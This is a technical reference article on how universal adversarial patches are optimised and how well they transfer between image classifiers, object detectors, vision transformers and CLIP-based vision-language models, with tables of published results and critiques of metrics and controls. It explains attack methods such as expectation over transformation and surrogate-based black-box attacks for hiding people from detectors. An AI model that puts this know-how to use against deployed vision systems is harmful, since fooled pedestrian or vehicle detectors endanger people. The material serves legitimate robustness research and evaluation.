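# Transferability of universal adversarial patches across models, datasets and detectors

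## What is a universal adversarial patch, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A universal adversarial patch is a visible pattern optimised to make a computer vision model err on many different pictures. It can be pasted into a digital photograph or printed as a sticker. The best-known example comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). The researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, an image-recognition network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put their sticker on the table, the network's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

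Patches are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to cause an error. Most adversarial examples make tiny changes to every pixel of one particular image. A patch completely replaces a small area and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. People can see the patch, but they may mistake it for art. Its maker does not need to know the scene in advance, so one person can design a patch and many others can print it.

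Designing a patch requires a model, and usually full access to its internals. A camera or online service will often run a different model with private weights. Researchers therefore optimise the patch on a surrogate model, which they have on their own computers, and then test it on a target model. The target model is different from the target class, which is the wrong label the patch is meant to produce, such as "toaster" in the example. Transfer is any effect the patch has on a model, dataset or setting that was not used to optimise it.

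### What classifiers and detectors output

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The scores sum to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this list of scores the softmax vector in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. ImageNet, the dataset behind most research classifiers, has 1,000 classes in its standard version and counts one label as correct for each picture, even when the picture shows several things. Brown and colleagues suspect that patches exploit this single-label rule, though they did not test the idea. They suggest that a network that must give one label learns to pick out the most salient item, and that a patch can be more salient to the network than any real object.

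An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. One-stage detectors produce the list in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first of the widely used YOLO family of such detectors. Its network divides the picture into a 7-by-7 grid and predicts two boxes per grid cell, 98 in all. Each box has a position, a width, a height and a confidence value, which estimates whether the box holds any object and how well it fits. Fit is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Later detectors have a similar score for whether any object is present, usually called objectness. The network also predicts a probability for every class in each cell. The final score is the class probability multiplied by the box confidence, and the detector discards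 boxes with low scores.

Several boxes usually remain around the same object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes how the program discards boxes under a confidence threshold, sorts the rest by score, keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU. It then repeats the last two steps with the boxes that remain.

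A hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object, must push the score of every box that fits the object below the detection threshold, because one box left above it still counts as a detection. *Daedalus* (2019) counts 10,647 boxes per image in the full output of YOLOv3. An appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that is not there, needs only one box to score above the threshold.

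*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard two-stage detector. A small network first scores about 20,000 preset reference boxes on a typical image for objectness, the likelihood that a box contains an object of any class. Non-maximum suppression then removes overlapping boxes, leaving about 2,000 proposals. The top-ranked ones, typically 300 according to *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016), go to a second stage that gives each a class and a tighter box. A patch that lowers objectness in a YOLO model changes a score that largely decides the final detections. The nearest equivalent score in Faster R-CNN only decides which regions reach the second stage, which classifies them separately.

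The third design uses a transformer, the attention-based architecture now standard in language modelling. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as DETR. The model outputs a fixed number of predictions, 100 on the common benchmark COCO, and labels each as either an object or "no object". During training, an algorithm matches every real object to exactly one prediction, so the model learns not to produce duplicates and needs no suppression step.

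The boundaries between types of detector have since blurred. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a one-stage detector that also works without non-maximum suppression, but they note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it. They call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time family in industry, which is plausible, though they are describing their own product line.

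Someone attacking a closed system may not know which detector design it uses, and a patch's success rate can depend heavily on that design. In tests on pedestrian detectors, *AdvSerial* (2026) reports a success rate of 87% for a patch made with YOLOv5 and tested on YOLOv2, but only 4% to 30% for patches made with YOLO models and tested on Faster R-CNN.

### The patch objective

Brown and colleagues define their patch as the solution of one optimisation problem:

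$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\ t\sim T,\ l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the pixels of the patch, the only thing being optimized. The image $x$ comes from the training set $X$, the transformation $t$ comes from a range $T$ that includes rotations and changes of size, and the position $l$ comes from the range $L$ of positions in the image. The operator $A$ transforms the patch and pastes it into the image at that position. $\Pr(\hat{y}\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the model gives to the target class $\hat{y}$ for the resulting image. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws of image, transformation and position, and $\arg\max$ gives the patch for which that average is highest.

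The logarithm gives more weight to pictures on which the patch is failing. A picture in which "toaster" already has a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average, while one in which it has 0.01 contributes about −4.6. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from pictures where the probability is low, which pushes the search towards a pattern that works on nearly every picture.

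In each optimisation step, the program draws a batch of images and, for each image, a random size, rotation and position for the patch. It pastes in the current patch, runs the model and records the log-probability of the target class. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each patch pixel would raise the average log-probability. This requires the model's weights, because the gradient is calculated backwards through both the model and the pasting operation. Finally, the program moves the pixels a little in that direction, keeps them within the range of valid colours, and repeats the process with new random draws. Papers often call this "training" a patch, but the model stays fixed.

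*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging over transformations, called expectation over transformation (EOT). Ordinary adversarial images often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes, so EOT samples new changes of this kind at every optimisation step. The resulting image tolerates roughly the range of changes sampled. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, presumably because they had not trained it on larger rotations.

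Other attack goals change the quantity inside the brackets but keep the averaging. An untargeted patch, for which any wrong answer counts as success, can lower the probability of the correct label, and a patch meant to hide an object can lower the scores of the boxes around it.

The objective averages over images, transformations and positions, but not over models. $\Pr$ is the surrogate's probability, so the patch is optimized for success on that network only. Transfer to another model is therefore a by-product, unless the patch maker also averages over several surrogates (an ensemble), as Brown and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

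### Universal across scenes, robust across views

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern led a classifier to label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. The pattern is robust because it still works when the angle, distance and lighting change, but it is not universal, since they computed it for that one turtle and had no reason to expect it to work on anything else. In the formula, they averaged over $t$ and kept the object fixed, while Brown and colleagues also averaged over $x$. Athalye and colleagues also penalised visible differences from the original texture, which the plain patch objective does not do.

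Most work on road signs, like the turtle, tests whether one altered object keeps working across many views. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) uses EOT to make an altered sign work from a range of angles and distances. A high rate in such a study means that one sign held up well as the car approached, but it gives no evidence that the same pattern would work on a different object. Studies of people fall in between. A patch optimised on photographs of many pedestrians is universal over pedestrians, but that doesn't establish whether it works on a bus.

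Papers use "universal" in different senses. Wiyatno and colleagues define a universal attack as one change that confuses the model on all or most images. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations as misleading "multiple inputs and models", which makes transfer part of the definition. Wiyatno's narrower sense is more useful because a patch can succeed on nearly every image for one model and fail entirely on another.

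### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer to another model is the most studied kind. Brown and colleagues tested it by optimising a patch on four ImageNet classifiers and then trying it on a fifth.

Another kind of transfer is across data, and papers do not always distinguish its two cases. The patch may be applied to new photographs while the model stays the same, which tests whether it is universal beyond the images used to make it. Or the target model may have been trained on different images. In practice, a change of training data often comes with a change of architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measured the effects of data and architecture separately, but for whole-image attacks, not patches. It ran each attack on 3,540 ordered pairs drawn from 60 detectors. Transfer rose when two detectors shared a backbone (the layers that turn pixels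 into features) and also when they shared training or pretraining data. Which of these mattered more depended on the attack.

Detectors of quite different design can have such a common origin. Redmon, Ren, Carion and their colleagues all started from layers pretrained on ImageNet.

Transfer to another task means, for instance, using a patch made to fool classifiers against a detector. Brown and colleagues guessed that a detector would report a toaster where the patch is and detect everything else as usual. If so, a patch that fools classifiers well would be poor at hiding objects from a detector. The figures in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) fit that guess. Patches not optimised for detection lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, the standard detector score, from 36.88 to 33.62, and YOLOv8's from 36.69 to 33.41. Part of that loss of about three points could come from the patch covering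 objects, which only a control patch of the same size can settle. Adding image noise to the patch lowered YOLOv8's score to 15.87, but noise can harm a detector without any patch.

The fourth kind is transfer from screen to print. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, divide a physical attack into designing the pattern digitally, manufacturing it, capturing it with a camera and attacking the model. Bending, changes of light and limited camera resolution can weaken the pattern, and printers add errors too. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next and added random colour errors to their transformations.

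An experiment may involve one or more of these changes. The toaster sticker on the table tested only the change to print, because VGG16 was among the models used to make the patch. The test on the unseen fifth classifier was digital. Brown and colleagues changed both model and medium by pointing a phone app at the printed sticker. The sticker had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

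### What the attacker has access to

With white-box access, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients on it, so the patch does not need to transfer between models. Any lesser access is called black-box, a term that covers very different settings. Brown and colleagues used it for a model they did not use while making the patch. Wei and colleagues use it for an attacker who can submit images and collect the model's predictions. Anyone comparing two "black-box" success rates has to check which definition each paper uses.

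In the most restricted case, the attacker has only surrogate models and no contact with the target before the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, calls this "no interactive access" and rates it the hardest setting because the attacker learns nothing from failure. It is also the natural setting for patches in the street. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes transfer from surrogates as the mainstream approach against detectors, partly because detectors respond in real time. Surrogate-only attackers who can guess the target's backbone or training data can pick a closer surrogate.

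Other attackers can query the model by submitting an image, reading the output and adjusting their attack. Their options depend heavily on what the service returns, which may be scores for all classes, scores for the top few, or only labels. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes many real detectors as "score-only black boxes", which return confidence values but no gradients.

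Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many queries a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier needs when the classifier returns less information. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned scores for every class, 49,624 when it returned only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial image service charged at the time, an attack would cost from under $30 to roughly $6,500 per image. These attacks made small perturbations to single pictures. Finding a patch that works on many scenes is a different search problem, so the ratio between the settings is more informative than the counts.

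An attack can also combine a surrogate with queries. Suya and colleagues call an attack hybrid if it starts from a solution found on a surrogate and refines it with queries, or if it uses the target's outputs to make the surrogate more like the target.

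## How is transfer measured, and when can two results be compared?

Researchers measure transfer by testing a patch on the target model and scoring the model's outputs. They use several scores, and the choice of score can change a result severalfold.

### Scores for classifiers

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, optimised ten patches, each aimed at a different target class, on three classifiers at once. They then pasted the patches into 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ran 127 classifiers on the results. Clean accuracy is the share of unpatched photographs that a model labels correctly. Accuracy under patch, which they call robust accuracy, is the same share with the patch pasted in. Targeted success is the share of patched photographs for which the model returns the target class:

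$$S_k = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\mathbf{A}}\big[\mathcal{A}_k(x \oplus \mathbf{A}\delta,\ y_t)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $\mathbf{A}$ is a random rotation and shift, $\oplus$ pastes the result into the image $x$, and $y_t$ is the target class. $\mathcal{A}_k$ equals 1 if $y_t$ is among the model's $k$ highest-scoring classes and 0 otherwise. Replacing $y_t$ with the correct label gives accuracy under patch.

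Targeted success depends heavily on $k$. On GoogLeNet, which was not used to optimise the patches, it was 9.0% for the top class, 32.6% for the top five and 48.2% for the top ten. Only the first figure applies to a program that acts on the top label alone. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 46.9%, so it lost about a third of its correct answers. The patches were much better at causing some error than at causing the intended one. The gap was wider for classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. One such ResNet-50 dropped from 62.5% to 49.5% accuracy but returned the target class for only 0.5% of photographs.

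A patch's size and position also affect its score. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, reused the same ten patches. They counted any wrong label as a success and included only photographs the model had labelled correctly without a patch. On 224-pixel images, the patch aimed at "plate" fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of photographs when it was 50 pixels wide and placed at random, and on 19% when it was 25 pixels wide. The 50-pixel patch fooled the model on 32% of photographs when placed at a fixed set of positions near the centre, and on 46% when placed over the object. Some of that last gain may come from covering the object.

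The paper also reports how often a patch works in at least one of 12,544 candidate grid positions per image. By this measure, the 50-pixel patch succeeds on 84% of photographs and a 10-pixel version on 69%. The paper says the 10-pixel patch covers barely 2% of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%. These success rates reflect the position where the model is most vulnerable, so an attacker who places one patch without testing it should expect something closer to the random-placement figure.

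### Scores for detectors

Most detector studies report mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of average precision (AP) over classes. To compute AP for one class, a program sorts the detector's boxes for that class by score and works down the list. A box counts as correct if its IoU with an unmatched true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. After each box, the program computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Hiding attacks usually concern only people, in which case mAP is just the AP for "person".

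The measured result depends on what researchers use as ground truth. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the detector's own output on the unpatched images, so every detector scores 100 before the attack, and people the detector already misses are not counted. With human annotations, the starting score is lower (about 37 in *The Unseen Adversaries*) and differs between detectors, so drops under the two conventions are on different scales.

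*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) differs from Huang and colleagues' protocol in several ways. It scores detections against annotated boxes and averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires tighter boxes. It also puts a patch on each person with a probability of one half, so average precision drops less than it would if everyone wore one.

A patch can lower mAP even when the detector still finds the person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes two ways this happens. The patch can break one box into several partial ones, none of which overlaps the true box enough to count as a match, or it can shrink the box, for example to the upper body. The paper argues that a car would still brake in both cases, which is plausible but depends on how the rest of its software handles a small or misplaced box.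 The ordinary attack success rate, which the paper defines as one minus the share of true boxes that the detector still matches, has the same weakness because it uses the same matching rule.

The paper's replacement, the practical attack success rate (PASR), counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all, and counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The criterion for each person is strict, but the one for images is lenient because a patch has ten chances to succeed in a photograph of ten people. A patch of random noise scores 23% on Faster R-CNN by PASR and 17% by the ordinary rate.

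Mean average precision depends on the order of the scores and hardly at all on their size. A patch that halved every score could leave mean average precision unchanged, but a system that acted only on scores above 0.5 would then miss every object. Measuring success at a confidence threshold captures this loss directly, but studies choose different thresholds. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) counts an object as missing when no box with a score above 0.5 matches it. *MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.75 for its camera tests. A person detected with a score of 0.6 is visible under the first rule and hidden under the second. Raising the threshold makes a hiding attack look stronger and an appearing attack look weaker.

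Measuring an appearing attack requires a rule for which new boxes to attribute to the patch. *APRICOT* (2019), a set of photographs of printed patches, counts a detection as a "fooling event" if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10 and its confidence is above 0.30. The event is targeted if the detected class matches the patch's target. The untargeted count includes some correct detections of real objects, because a patch stuck on a bench also overlaps the box for the bench. A stricter confidence threshold might not remove them, since fooling and non-fooling detections had similar confidence scores. The targeted count is less affected by this problem and much lower. Using the targeted rule, *Segment and Complete* (2021) reports 7.97% success for the APRICOT patches against an undefended Faster R-CNN.

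The unit counted depends on the attack's goal. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) divides by the number of detected objects for hiding attacks and by the number of images for appearing attacks. Hiding half of all detected people and adding a false object to half of all images both give a rate of 50%, but they do different amounts of damage.

### Why a control patch is needed

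Covering part of a person makes them harder to detect, whatever the pattern on the cover. Huang and colleagues measured this with three plain patches, which they put on people in the 288 test photographs of INRIA, a pedestrian dataset. With the clean predictions set to 100, a plain grey patch lowered mAP to 61.75 for Faster R-CNN, 67.75 for YOLOv2 and 81.86 for YOLOv5. For any optimised patch of that size, about 38 points of the drop on Faster R-CNN therefore come from covering the person, roughly twice as many as on YOLOv5.

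White and random-noise patches gave results within 3.5 points of grey on all eight detectors. Ordinary pictures can do more harm. Zhou and colleagues make patches that imitate a chosen picture, and they tested the unaltered picture too. It brought YOLOv3-tiny down to 57.04, compared with 80.69 for grey. A patch that looks like a painting or a portrait should therefore be compared with that image as well. (The grey scores in the two papers agree to the second decimal on all eight detectors, so they probably share code or figures and do not confirm each other.)

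Targeted attacks on classifiers need a different control. A grey square will rarely make a classifier output "toaster", but a photograph of a toaster might, so Brown and colleagues tested one. They found that it did much worse than their patches. Physical tests need controls too. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) displays patches on a screen and repeats the test with a black screen and with random noise.

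### The transfer ratio

Once a control exists, it becomes possible to ask how much of a patch's effect on the surrogate survives on the target. The transfer ratio is this reference's own yardstick, and the ratios below are its own arithmetic on published scores:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{c_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{target}}}{c_{\text{surrogate}} - p_{\text{surrogate}}}$$

Here $c$ is the mAP with the control patch and $p$ is the mAP with the adversarial patch. Success rates rise as the attack improves, so both differences change sign for them. A ratio of 0 means the adversarial patch does no more than the control on the target, and a ratio of 1 means it removes as many points on the target as on the surrogate.

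Huang and colleagues compare T-SEA, which varies the images, the surrogate model and the patch during optimisation, with the older AdvPatch. They optimised the patches for both methods on YOLOv2.

| Patch | mAP on YOLOv2 (surrogate) | mAP on Faster R-CNN (target) | Ratio of drops from 100 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 67.75 | 61.75 | 1.19 | none (control) |
| AdvPatch | 5.66 | 39.27 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
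| T-SEA | 1.73 | 16.38 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

T-SEA's corrected ratio is (61.75 − 16.38) / (67.75 − 1.73) = 45.37 / 66.02, or about 0.69. AdvPatch's is 22.48 / 62.09, or about 0.36. Uncorrected drops overstate both ratios, especially for AdvPatch, the weaker patch. They also give the grey square, which was not optimised, a ratio above 1. Using the noise or white patch as the control changes T-SEA's ratio only slightly, to 0.68 or 0.66 respectively.

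The ratio should be read alongside the raw scores, because it depends on how much a grey patch harms each detector and doesn't measure the strength of the attack. For T-SEA on YOLOv5 the ratio is 1.14, because grey harms YOLOv5 less than it harms the surrogate and leaves more points for the patch to remove. A patch that removes 10 points from the surrogate and 9 from the target scores 0.9 but is too weak to be useful.

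It also depends on the underlying measure. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* retested T-SEA, again trained on YOLOv2, on eight datasets other than INRIA, with random noise as the control.

| Measure | YOLOv2: noise, then T-SEA | Faster R-CNN: noise, then T-SEA | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 81.74, 20.71 | 82.50, 53.39 | 0.48 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 17.13, 73.26 | 17.04, 32.41 | 0.27 |
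| PASR (%) | 16.42, 67.18 | 23.07, 26.03 | 0.06 |

About half of the effect transfers when measured by mAP, but almost none does when measured by PASR, because the patch completely hides a person in only three more images per hundred than noise does. This contrast helps the paper's case, since the paper introduces PASR together with a new patch designed to do well on it. Still, the two mechanisms it describes are real, and a patch that mostly damages boxes on an unfamiliar detector would produce this pattern. The 0.48 is not comparable to the 0.69 from the earlier table because the photographs and the control both differ.

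Zhou and colleagues' transferability score has a similar purpose. It averages the fall in mAP, relative to the grey and noise controls, over detectors. However, five of the eight detectors were also used to make their ensemble patch. From their published figures, the patch lowers mAP by 55.5% relative to grey over all eight detectors, and by 37.5% over the three that were not used to make it.

### Reading a transfer table

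A table may also mix protocols. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches*, the overview of attacks lists published results for earlier methods beside a new method tested under the paper's own protocol, so the rows do not form a ranking. Retests under one protocol are safer. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* proposes such a framework and applies it to three attacks. For any other table, these are the things to check:

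- Control: look for a grey, noise or picture patch of the same size in the same position. Without one, the table can rank its own patches but cannot show how much of the harm comes from the pattern.
- Patch area: find out whether it is fixed, and whether it is a share of the image or of the object. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) counts a success only if the patches stay under a stated area. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) also splits success by object size, which a single average conceals.
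- Held-out models: check which models the "black-box average" includes. T-SEA's average mAP of 9.16 covers seven unseen detectors, five of them from the same YOLO family as the surrogate. The five average 5.4 and the other two 18.5.
- Held-out images: the test photographs should be different from those used to make the patch. Huang and colleagues optimised on 614 and tested on 288 others, and Pintor and colleagues used 20 and 5,000.
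- Repeated runs: Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 images, which leaves a margin of about five points either way near 50%. That covers the choice of images but not luck in the optimisation. In Kimhi and colleagues' tests, three patches made by the same recipe for different classes fooled ResNet-50 at rates from 32% to 39%.
- Targeted or untargeted: a targeted rate needs its value of $k$ or its confidence threshold, and an untargeted one needs the model's error rate with the control patch.

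## How well do patches transfer between image classifiers and to vision-language models?

Patches transfer between convolutional networks, the older standard design for image classifiers, but they usually cause errors without producing the label the attacker intended. A patch optimised on a few of these networks typically lowers the accuracy of another by 20 to 35 points. The same patches reduce the accuracy of transformers far less. Among models that combine vision and language, the best evidence comes from robot controllers, where a patch almost disabled a close relative of the model it was optimised on but barely affected an unrelated one.

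### The toaster patch on a fifth model

Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For their black-box test, they optimised one patch on four of these and measured how often it made the fifth predict the target class. They compared this patch with one optimised on all five models, with patches optimised and tested on a single model, and with a photograph of a toaster as the control. They placed the patch at a random position in every test image.

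Brown and colleagues plot success against the patch's share of the image but give no table of rates. Success rises with size, and the black-box patch has to cover more of the image than the white-box ones before it works reliably. It needs this size partly because it must produce one chosen class on any photograph, at any position, on a network that was not used to design it. They contrast this with an attack that fools the classifier on most images in a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures by changing one pixel, 0.1% of the image. That attack chooses its pixel separately for each picture, succeeds with any wrong answer and has access to the model.

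A patch probably has to be larger to fool the unfamiliar fifth network because some of its effect on the surrogates comes from quirks of those networks, and only the part that the fifth network shares will transfer. A larger patch produces more of this shared effect. It also hides more of the real scene, which would otherwise influence the predicted label.

The four surrogates were less varied than four unrelated models would have been, because VGG16 and VGG19 are nearly the same design at different depths. When either was held out, the other was among the surrogates.

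### Ten patches on 127 classifiers

Pintor and colleagues tested far more targets. Each of their ten patches is 50 pixels square and covers about 5% of a 224-pixel image. They optimised the patches on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, rotating them by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting them by up to 68 pixels from the centre. Their detailed results cover 15 classifiers in five groups of three. The table below gives the mean for each group, in per cent.

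| Group | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy under patch | Targeted success, top label | Targeted success, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates (AlexNet, ResNet18, SqueezeNet) | 61.3 | 16.5 | 43.2 | 79.3 |
| Standard training (GoogLeNet, MobileNet, Inception v3) | 71.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 | 35.0 |
| Adversarial training (three ResNet-50s) | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Extra data augmentation | 67.3 | 43.9 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
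| Much more training data | 79.5 | 66.9 | 4.7 | 31.5 |

On the standard classifiers, the patches cause about half as much accuracy loss as on the surrogates (23.6 points against 44.8), but they produce the target class only a sixth as often. Targeted success also varies a lot within a group. It was 10.6% on Inception v3 and 1.7% on MobileNet, so someone who tests a patch on only one unseen model could badly misjudge how well it transfers.

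"About half" is an upper estimate, since some of the loss comes from covering part of the picture. Pintor and colleagues ran randomly generated patches on the 127 models, and accuracy under those patches followed almost directly from accuracy on clean photographs. That relationship was weaker for optimised patches, so the pattern matters. However, the table doesn't list accuracy under random patches, so the loss from covering the picture can't be subtracted.

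The same caution applies to the adversarially trained models, which were trained on deliberately attacked images. Pintor and colleagues conclude that patches can make these models err without making them predict the attacker's chosen class. But any opaque square may have caused much of the 14.5-point loss, in which case little of the optimised pattern's effect transfers.

A low success rate for transferred patches does not prove that a model resists patches. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) reports attacks on classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-pixel images, using patches that covered about 14% of the image. Under transferred patches, a model with ordinary adversarial training kept 17% accuracy and one with shared adversarial training kept 33%. Under the strongest of four attacks, both fell to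 6%. The transferred figures are relevant for an attacker who has only surrogate models, but judging how weak the model really is requires the lower figure.

### What old surrogates can establish

AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet18 date from 2012 to 2016, and few people would now choose them as surrogates for a modern vision system. If a patch made on them also works on a newer model, that is good evidence that the newer model shares a weakness with them. Failure is only weak evidence that the newer model is safe, because a patch made on a better surrogate might have worked.

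These patches are also not very strong against the surrogates themselves, where they produce the target class on 43% of photographs, and on only 26% for AlexNet. Pintor and colleagues call their benchmark a quick, approximate first check and say that attacking the target model directly is more accurate. The benchmark can rank defences quickly, but its success rates are closer to a lower bound on the risk than to an estimate of it.

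Still, the table suggests that models trained on more data may lose less accuracy. The group trained on far more data loses the least, 12.6 points, and two of its three models lose under 9, though their higher starting accuracy may account for some of that. More data did not obviously protect against steering toward the target class, since these models put that class in their top ten for 31.5% of photographs.

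### Between convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of squares, often 16 pixels wide, and uses attention to combine information from all the squares at every layer. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal tested the ten ImageNet-Patch patterns on convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny. The table leaves out the three surrogates, and all its figures are percentages except the points lost.

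| Classifier | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy under patch | Points lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 21.85 | 7.04 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.06 | 51.62 | 26.44 | 4.49 |
| GoogLeNet | 76.46 | 47.39 | 29.07 | 10.93 |
| VGG-16 | 78.30 | 46.45 | 31.85 | 11.74 |
| Xception | 74.94 | 38.88 | 36.06 | 8.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10 | 82.68 | 2.42 | 0.71 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.74 | 83.71 | 2.03 | 0.67 |

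The five unseen convolutional networks lose 29 points on average, and the two transformers lose about 2. Covering 5% of a picture could easily cause a 2-point drop by itself, so for practical purposes these patches did not transfer to transformers.

Attacks may transfer poorly to transformers from any surrogate model, or only from convolutional ones. *FG-UAP* (2022) bears on this question, though it studies faint universal perturbations spread over the whole image, not patches. Perturbations made on AlexNet, GoogLeNet or VGG16 had fooling rates (the share of images whose label changes) of 39% to 93% on other convolutional networks, but only 14% to 32% on three sizes of the transformer DeiT. The largest DeiT was always the least affected.

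Perturbations made on transformers transferred well to convolutional networks, especially AlexNet and the VGGs. Transformers were difficult targets even for perturbations made on other transformers, with a best rate of 36.79%. Transfer therefore depends on its direction, and the target's design seems to matter more than whether the source and target belong to the same family. This is less certain for visible patches, because a patch concentrates a very large change in a few of the image squares that a transformer takes as input.

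Patches made for a single image also transfer poorly. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that patches computed on a ResNet or a DeiT did not transfer to other models, and cited earlier work that found "remarkably low" transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. The patches could also lose much of their effect when shifted out of alignment with the transformer's grid. Shao (2023) notes in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* that earlier patch attacks on transformers depended on perfect alignment, which nobody can arrange for a physical patch. Shao's own patches, made by a generator network, work at any position in the view.

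Universal patches can fool vision transformers when an attacker can optimise against them directly. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% at making four transformers miss a person. They describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they transferred the method, not the patches. They adapted a technique designed for convolutional detectors and ran a separate optimisation for each transformer, with patches that filled 30% to 60% of the image. The success rates are therefore not evidence about unseen models. The paper's one real cross-model example is a single photograph, in which a patch made for one Google transformer lowered another's "person" probability from 99.35% to 30.28%.

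### From classifiers to detectors

Kumar and Agarwal tested the ImageNet-Patch patterns on five object detectors. The three-point losses on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 mentioned earlier come from this test. The other three detectors, YOLO versions 9 to 11, lost between 3.02 and 4.38 points of mAP.

All five detectors lost a similar share of their starting score, from 7.9% to 9.1%. The same ten patches lowered the accuracy of classifiers they had not been made on by anywhere from 2 to 36 points. A pattern that exploited particular weaknesses ought to hurt some detectors much more than others, as it did with classifiers, while an opaque square that hides part of the scene would hurt them all about equally. This suggests that most of the detectors' three- or four-point loss came from the patches hiding part of the scene, though the study had no control patch to confirm it.

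Adding image noise lowered the five detectors' scores by a further 13 to 18 points. Kumar and Agarwal take this as proof that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classification to detection, but their detection results have no column for noise alone.

The classifier results are better evidence than the detection results that noise and patches reinforce each other. Gaussian noise raised the patches' success rate from 7.04% to 27.72% on ResNet-50 and from 0.71% to 4.14% on ViT-B/16. These rates closely match the targeted rates that Pintor and colleagues found on the models both studies tested, so they are presumably targeted rates too. There is no reason to expect noise alone to make a network predict "plate" or "banana" that often. The noise more likely degrades the evidence for the real object, which makes it easier for the patch to change the prediction. The detection test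 measured only mAP, which cannot separate that effect from the ordinary damage noise does.

### CLIP encoders and the models built on them

Vision-language models take both pictures and text as input. Many process pictures with an image encoder from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Because so many systems contain a CLIP encoder or a close variant, a pattern that disrupts one encoder could in principle affect many seemingly unrelated products.

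*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single perturbation for all images to push the embedding of each altered image away from that of the original. It used pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders, and each step targeted the few that the perturbation was currently fooling least. The perturbation affected classification, image search, captioning and question answering on models outside the pool, and larger pools gave better transfer. The main experiments used faint noise over the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 12 of 255 brightness levels. They provide good evidence of shared weaknesses in CLIP encoders, but little evidence of how well a patch in one corner would transfer.

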